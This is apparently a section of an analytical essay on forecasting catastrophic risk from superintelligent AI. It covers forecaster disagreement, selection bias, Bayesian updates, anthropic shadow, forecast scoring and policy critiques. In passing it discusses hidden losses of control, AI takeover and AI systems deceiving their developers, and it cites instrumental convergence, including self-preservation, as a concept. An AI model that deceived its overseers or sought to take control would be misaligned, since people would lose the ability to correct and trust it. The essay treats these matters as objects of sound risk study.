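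### Where the disagreement comes from

The forecasts vary partly because they cover different outcomes. In the 2022 tournament, the same experts gave 12% for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 and 3% for extinction, a ratio of four to one. For superforecasters the ratio was almost six to one. The gap was far larger among the sceptics of 2023, who gave 0.12% for extinction or permanent collapse but 7.6% for a wider set of bad outcomes. Many of the forecasters who doubt that AI will cause extinction do so because killing everyone is hard. Teams in the tournament pointed out that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would gain little by hunting them down.

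Between the worried experts and the sceptics, the choice of outcome and period changes the apparent disagreement enormously:

| Question | Worried experts | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or permanent collapse by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| Over 60% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| Any of the bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Any of the bad outcomes by 3023 | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

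Broadening the outcome brings the ratio between the groups' forecasts much closer to 1, and extending the period as well brings it nearly to 1. But the forecasts for this century still differ greatly under every definition. The gap by 2100 is 20 percentage points for extinction or permanent collapse, 31 for the death of over 60% of people, and 27 for the full set of bad outcomes. Extending the period to 3023 reduces the gap to 10.

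How much of the disagreement comes from arrival dates depends on which milestone counts as arrival. Both groups gave close to a 90% chance of very capable AI by 2100. Dividing each group's risk estimate by that chance gives a conditional risk of about 23% for the worried experts and 0.13% for the sceptics, so at this milestone they disagree almost entirely about what happens after arrival. But the sceptics don't expect AI to become the dominant force until 2450. Someone who defines arrival as dominance, which is arguably closer to superintelligence, would say that the groups disagree mainly about dates.

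The 2022 tournament produced a similar result. The experts who took part in its follow-up put the risk of extinction by 2100 nine times as high as the superforecasters did. When both groups assumed AGI by 2070, the ratio fell to six, which leaves a factor of 1.5 for disagreement about whether AGI will arrive by then. If participants were thinking only of AI when they answered, disagreement about the risk given AGI accounts for about four fifths of the difference on a logarithmic scale.

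Arrival dates matter much more within one person's forecast. The 2026 panel's experts put the risk by 2100 five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress, and the risk by 2030 twelve times as high. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts across all questions came from uncertainty within individual experts, and the other half from disagreement between them. Those questions were about AI progress in general, so the proportions may differ for catastrophe.

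The remaining disagreement about conditional risk seems to come from different starting points. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts started from the many species that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The worried group also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps more than the sceptics did. Neither starting point is unreasonable, and eight weeks of discussion hardly changed anybody's mind.

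### Who answers

Asked nearly the same question, about extinction or permanent disempowerment, the safety leaders gave a median of 25% and the AI researchers gave 5%. The leaders answered more than two years later, and their estimates included causes other than AI. They were also attending a summit on existential risk, and people who think the risk is small rarely work on it. The 59 leaders counted were only those who agreed to share their answers.

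Selection affected the other groups too. Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants for their opposing views, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, helped find the worried ones. The study's estimates of 20% and 0.12% therefore represent the two ends of a debate and don't measure how many people are near either end. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of effective altruists, among whom concern about AI is common. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

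Critics have raised the same objection to surveys of AI researchers. Only 17% of those invited to a 2022 survey responded, and people worried about AI may be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about it. If so, the median for all researchers would be lower than the published one.

People's answers also depend on what they read first. The tournament's organisers gave participants a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. One participant, who put extinction at 22%, suspected that others didn't want to go above Ord's 10% for fear of looking extreme. Members of the public were far more suggestible. In one comparison, their median estimate for human extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the researchers changed the question's format and examples.

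Selection bias is strongest for the individual warnings. Reporters quoted Hubinger and Turner because their numbers were alarming, while an Anthropic employee who thinks the risk is 0.5% has little reason to announce it and would make no headlines. These five warnings show that some well-informed people hold such views, but not how common the views are among AI researchers.

Discounting for selection shouldn't go too far, however, because knowledge can also make people worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)? (2025)*, a survey of AI experts, found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek things like resources and self-preservation. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may have made the others more worried, or people who were already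 worried may have sought out the arguments. The survey can't separate these explanations, so a forecaster who gives the safety leaders less weight because they are worried may also be giving less weight to the people who have studied the question longest.

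## Revising and testing the estimates

The forecaster in the worked example puts the chance of catastrophe by the end of 2126 at 21.5%. That estimate will be out of date in ten years regardless, and how it should change depends on what has happened with superintelligence by then.

### After ten years without a catastrophe

Suppose 2036 ends and superintelligence hasn't arrived, which the forecaster thought had a 50% chance. The 15 points of risk from systems arriving in 2027–2036 disappear, leaving 6.5 points from later arrivals. By Bayes' rule, we divide the probability that both things happen (no arrival by 2036, and a later catastrophe) by the probability of no arrival:

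6.5% / 50% = 13%

The total has fallen by well over a third, but the risk for 2037–2046 has fallen only from 6.55% to 5.6%. That decade's risk no longer includes any delayed catastrophes from an earlier decade, but the chance that superintelligence arrives in it has doubled from 20% to 40%.

Now suppose superintelligence did arrive by 2036 and humanity hasn't passed the point of no return. The chance of this was 50% − 10.5% = 39.5%, and the original forecast leaves 4.5 points for delayed catastrophes from such systems. The remaining risk is 4.5/39.5, or 11.4%, before adding any residual risk. We can get the same answer from the conditional risk. The forecaster thought 30% of arrivals would end in catastrophe, and that 70% of those catastrophes would come within the decade. A dangerous arrival therefore had a 30% chance of getting this far, and a safe one was certain to:

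(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.09 / 0.79 = 11.4%

This second result is hard to use, because nobody can observe the point of no return. People at the end of 2036 would know only that nothing had visibly gone wrong. The table shows the risk they should estimate if some losses of control are still hidden at that point.

| Share of losses of control that are visible | Chance that it is already too late | Total chance of catastrophe |
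|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 11.4% |
| 80% | 5.0% | 15.9% |
| 50% | 11.7% | 21.8% |
| 0% | 21.0% | 30.0% |

In the last row, people have learned nothing from ten peaceful years, and the risk is still the 30% they started with. This could matter soon. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks it unlikely but realistic that humanity will pass the point of no return during 2027. A calm 2028 wouldn't rule that out. Better tools for detecting hidden misalignment would make quiet years more reassuring.

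Quiet years are also weak evidence about which forecasters are right. Suppose one forecaster puts the conditional risk at 5% and another at 90%, and we think each is equally likely to be right. If they agree about arrival dates, a decade without superintelligence doesn't favour either. If superintelligence arrives and every loss of control is visible, the first forecaster gave a 96.5% chance to a decade with no loss of control and the second gave 37%. If we see no loss, we should then be 72% confident in the first forecaster, or 59% if only half of the losses are visible.

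El Louadi argued in 2025 that sixty years without self-improving or strategically misaligned AI called for a Bayesian update towards scepticism about near-term catastrophe. But people who fear superintelligence and people who don't both expected no catastrophe from it before it existed, so the lack of one barely favours either view. The absence of self-improving AI was, at the time, better evidence about when superintelligence would arrive than about whether it would cause a catastrophe.

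### Whether survival counts as evidence

All of these updates treat survival as a sign of safety, as Ord does when he uses humanity's 2,000 centuries to set an upper limit on natural risk. But however dangerous the past was, anyone alive to study it will find that humanity survived. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described this bias in *Anthropic shadow* (2010).

An earlier paper, *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), illustrates the effect with a toy model. A catastrophe has probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. Among histories that still contain people, the share with a catastrophe in their past is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). If P is 50% and Q is 10%, that share is only 9%, so survivors who took their own past as typical would underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. The paper measures this bias with an "anthropic overconfidence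 parameter". Inferences from the past become unreliable when the parameter is above 1 and almost useless when it is far above 1.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the historical record isn't biased in this way. The reasoning is easiest to follow with near misses. Suppose events that could end humanity strike at a rate of λ per decade, and humanity survives each with probability Q. The chance of lasting T decades and seeing exactly n near misses is

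e^(−λ(1−Q)T) × e^(−λQT)(λQT)ⁿ/n! = e^(−λT)(λQT)ⁿ/n!

The first factor is the chance that no event was fatal, and the rest is the chance of n survivable events. The product is highest when λ = n/T, the rate in the record. High rates would hide more disasters from survivors, but they would also make survivors less likely, and the two effects cancel.

Someone who accepts the shadow drops the first factor, because nobody could have observed the alternative. The best estimate then rises to n/(QT). With three near misses in sixty years and an even chance of surviving each, the estimate is one event per decade instead of one every two decades.

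Thomas's side seems stronger. A prisoner who survives a firing squad has good reason to suspect that the soldiers missed on purpose, even though he could never have observed them hitting him. But survival can still be weaker evidence than it feels, because surviving a short period by luck is common even when the danger is high. In the earlier example, the forecaster with a 90% conditional risk still saw more than a one-in-three chance of getting through the first decade.

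On either view, we can also learn little about AI from the past. Tegmark and Bostrom's *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) derives an upper limit on the rate of cosmic catastrophes that avoids the selection effect, but it covers only dangers unrelated to human activity. The dispute would matter for superintelligence once it had arrived, and mainly for sudden extinction, since people who survived a takeover would eventually be able to notice that they had lost control.

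### Scoring the arrival forecasts

Researchers can check forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive before it exists, because the forecasts imply dates for earlier milestones. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, it is still an open question whether experts' dates have moved closer because of evidence or experts are continuing an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. The habit alone would make the predicted date one year later every year. The safety leaders' median of 2033, given in February 2026, doesn't fit that pattern because it was only seven years away, but their forecasts would be just as uninformative if they stayed seven years away as time passed.

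Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Some of the misses were large:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
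| Length of coding task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about progress than most forecasters on both tests. Progress in mathematics surprised people most. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of more than a thousand expected AI to solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd himself had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

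Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd found that reading their six-month predictions as six to eighteen months would have worked well. He attributes many of his own errors to early 2025, when he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last and guessed halfway between the faster and slower trends.

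Other checks are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey in which the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The forecasts for two other tests were fairly close, but the median was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment so far.

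A forecast's score can also depend on which version of it we check. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that METR's time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central trajectory from the team's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph the team had originally shared, which contained an error.

Success on milestones may also be weak evidence about superintelligence. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a computer must be able to grade them, so they leave out much of the mess of real work. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement were right, but says that whether AI will transform the world is a separate question. His distinction matters for the delay and the conditional risk because both depend on what AI does outside tests.

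### What the tournament's results show

The Forecasting Research Institute has scored the 38 questions from its 2022 tournament whose answers are now known. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds that, on four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, while domain experts had given 24.6%. One of these outcomes was a gold-medal performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

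Participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected far more direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air than there was. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters didn't beat a simple rule that extended current trends. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but it didn't clearly beat that rule either.

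The most direct correction for a forecaster who underestimated AI progress is to move their arrival dates earlier. If they already expected superintelligence this century, this changes the timing of the risk more than its size. In the worked example, moving all 20 percentage points of arrival probability for 2037–2046 into the decade before raises the first decade's risk from 10.5% to 14.7%, but raises the total only from 21.5% to 23.5%.

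Forecasters can move their AGI arrival dates much earlier and still think extinction unlikely. The tournament's superforecasters put extinction by 2100 at only 1% when they assumed AGI by 2070, so someone who accepts that figure and becomes certain of AGI by 2070 still has a much lower estimate than the worried experts. A wrong forecast about a maths contest isn't direct evidence about whether a superintelligence would want to take over or be able to.

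Fast AI progress may still be indirect evidence that the conditional risk is higher. The sceptics whom Rosenberg and colleagues studied assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and applied this both to AI progress and to its consequences. If the assumption has failed for progress, they have less reason to trust it for the consequences. Fast progress also leaves less time for safety research, which is another reason to raise the estimate of conditional risk.

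The tournament doesn't settle which risk estimates to trust. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk, and accuracy on topics like hydrogen prices may be irrelevant to judging superintelligence.

More forecasts can be checked in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. If he has, the experts will have given the outcome nine times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If he hasn't, that one result will tell us little about which group is better at forecasting AGI's arrival, because the superforecasters gave it 99% and the experts 91%.

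Conditional risk can't be tested on such a schedule. Forecasters can watch for indirect signs, such as whether AI systems deceive their developers, whether safety methods that work on weak systems still work on stronger ones, and whether companies stop when they find a problem. But turning any of these signs into a probability of catastrophe requires another judgement that nobody can score.

AI may not solve this problem soon. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. AI did significantly worse when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Even perfect skill at short-term conditional questions might not extend to questions about superintelligence.

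### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't rely on estimates of existential risk from AI at all. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept.
2. A probability can justify a restriction only if it comes from comparable past events, a reliable theory or a forecaster with a record of skill.
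3. Existential risk from AI has no comparable past events.
4. Nobody has a tested theory of how AI progress leads to catastrophe.
5. Nobody can show skill at forecasting such rare and distant events.
6. So these probabilities can't justify restrictions on AI.

We can estimate the risk of a globally catastrophic asteroid impact even though nobody has seen one. Thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size, and physics indicates how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. We have no equivalent for AI, because the uncertainty is about technology and government instead of a physical system.

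The fifth premise is more technical. Suppose two forecasters always know the true probability, but one never gives an estimate below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that the other is better under a logarithmic scoring rule, and around a trillion under the Brier score, which uses squared errors. This makes a habit of inflating tiny risks practically undetectable. The logarithmic rule also gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to something that happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to estimate high.

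This argument works well against someone who says 1% when the truth is one in a million, but less well against higher estimates. If the right figure were 5%, a forecaster who said 30% would look clearly worse after about fifteen comparable events. The obstacle there is the third premise, since we don't have that many.

One reader of the essay replied that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, but that is also a confident claim about the same unknowns. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't reduce the risk, and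 governments that wait for proof are also making a choice under uncertainty.

Another reader objected that nobody can say what the risk would be without any effort to reduce it. For climate change, we can imagine business as usual and then add policies, but AI companies work on making their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions. This is a good reason to state how much precaution a forecast assumes, as Christiano did. Forecasts are still useful, because a government can compare the risk under two policies without knowing what it would be with no precautions at all.

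*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that stating probabilities makes people accountable, because others can track who is consistently right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree about forecasts of progress. They think someone who has predicted milestones well deserves some trust when predicting later ones, provided the milestones are clearly defined and matter in the real world. Their objection is much stronger for the conditional risk than for the arrival distribution.

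Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that there is little empirical evidence, but thinks expert guesses may still be the best evidence available. He recommends that policymakers also express uncertainty in ways that don't need a probability.

### The search for comparable events

People have tried hardest to answer the third premise. Freitas-Groff collected comparisons for superhuman AGI and combined them in different ways, which gave chances of extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Estimates of the share of humanity's resources that AGI would control were much higher, from 5% to 60%.

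Freitas-Groff's comparison with intelligent species shows why the range is so wide. About half of the world's species of large animals died out after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant case, that suggests a 50% risk. But he also considers all eight species of great ape, of which only humans caused such extinctions, and the average falls to about 6%. Using all 450 or so species of primate, it is 0.1%. The extinction data are the same each time, so nearly all of the difference comes from which species are treated as similar to a superintelligence.

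Another weakness of comparing AI with past inventions is that the estimate depends heavily on the choice of prior, because there are few cases and none caused human extinction. To get a figure above zero, Freitas-Groff starts from a prior equivalent to half an extinction and half a safe invention. After twelve dangerous-looking inventions and no extinctions, this gives a risk of 0.5/13, or 3.8%, for the next one. A prior of one extinction and one safe invention would nearly double the risk to 1/14, or 7.1%.

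Data on today's AI don't help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but only for current technology, whereas people are worried about systems that don't exist yet.

Critics call this sort of argument "reference-class tennis" because each side answers the other with its preferred comparison. Freitas-Groff thinks it is still useful because it shows which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. That seems right, but it doesn't meet the standard set by Narayanan and Kapoor, who dismiss comparisons with animal extinctions and the industrial revolution because none of them helps establish whether people can build superintelligence or will lose control of it. A range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 can make extreme confidence look unreasonable,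 but a government can't use it to determine whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

### Does splitting by decade add false precision?

Dividing such an uncertain total into decades might seem to make things worse. The worked example turns one guess into ten, and its 6.55% for 2037–2046 looks far more exact than the forecaster's knowledge justifies.

But the split adds information that people can use to test and revise the forecast. Nobody can check a 21.5% risk by 2126 until 2126, but a 50% chance of superintelligence arriving by 2036 implies milestones that people can check within a few years. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by the end of 2036, the worked example's total falls to 13%, while a forecaster who started with the same total but never expected superintelligence before 2060 should hardly change their estimate.

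A difference between decades is worth taking seriously if it would remain even if the estimates were far off. Ord thought his own estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. In the worked example, the risk is 10.5% in the first decade and averages 0.24% per decade after 2056, a ratio of about 44 to 1. Even if the first number is three times too high and the second three times too low, the first decade is still about five times as dangerous. This conclusion would fail, however, if the forecaster were badly wrong about when superintelligence will arrive.

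The difference between 10.5% in the first decade and 6.55% in the second is much less reliable, because a small change in the delay could reverse it. The forecaster could say, with little loss of information, that about half of the risk comes before 2037, roughly 30% in the following decade and a fifth later. Giving the arrival probabilities and conditional risks separately would let others replace the ones they doubt.
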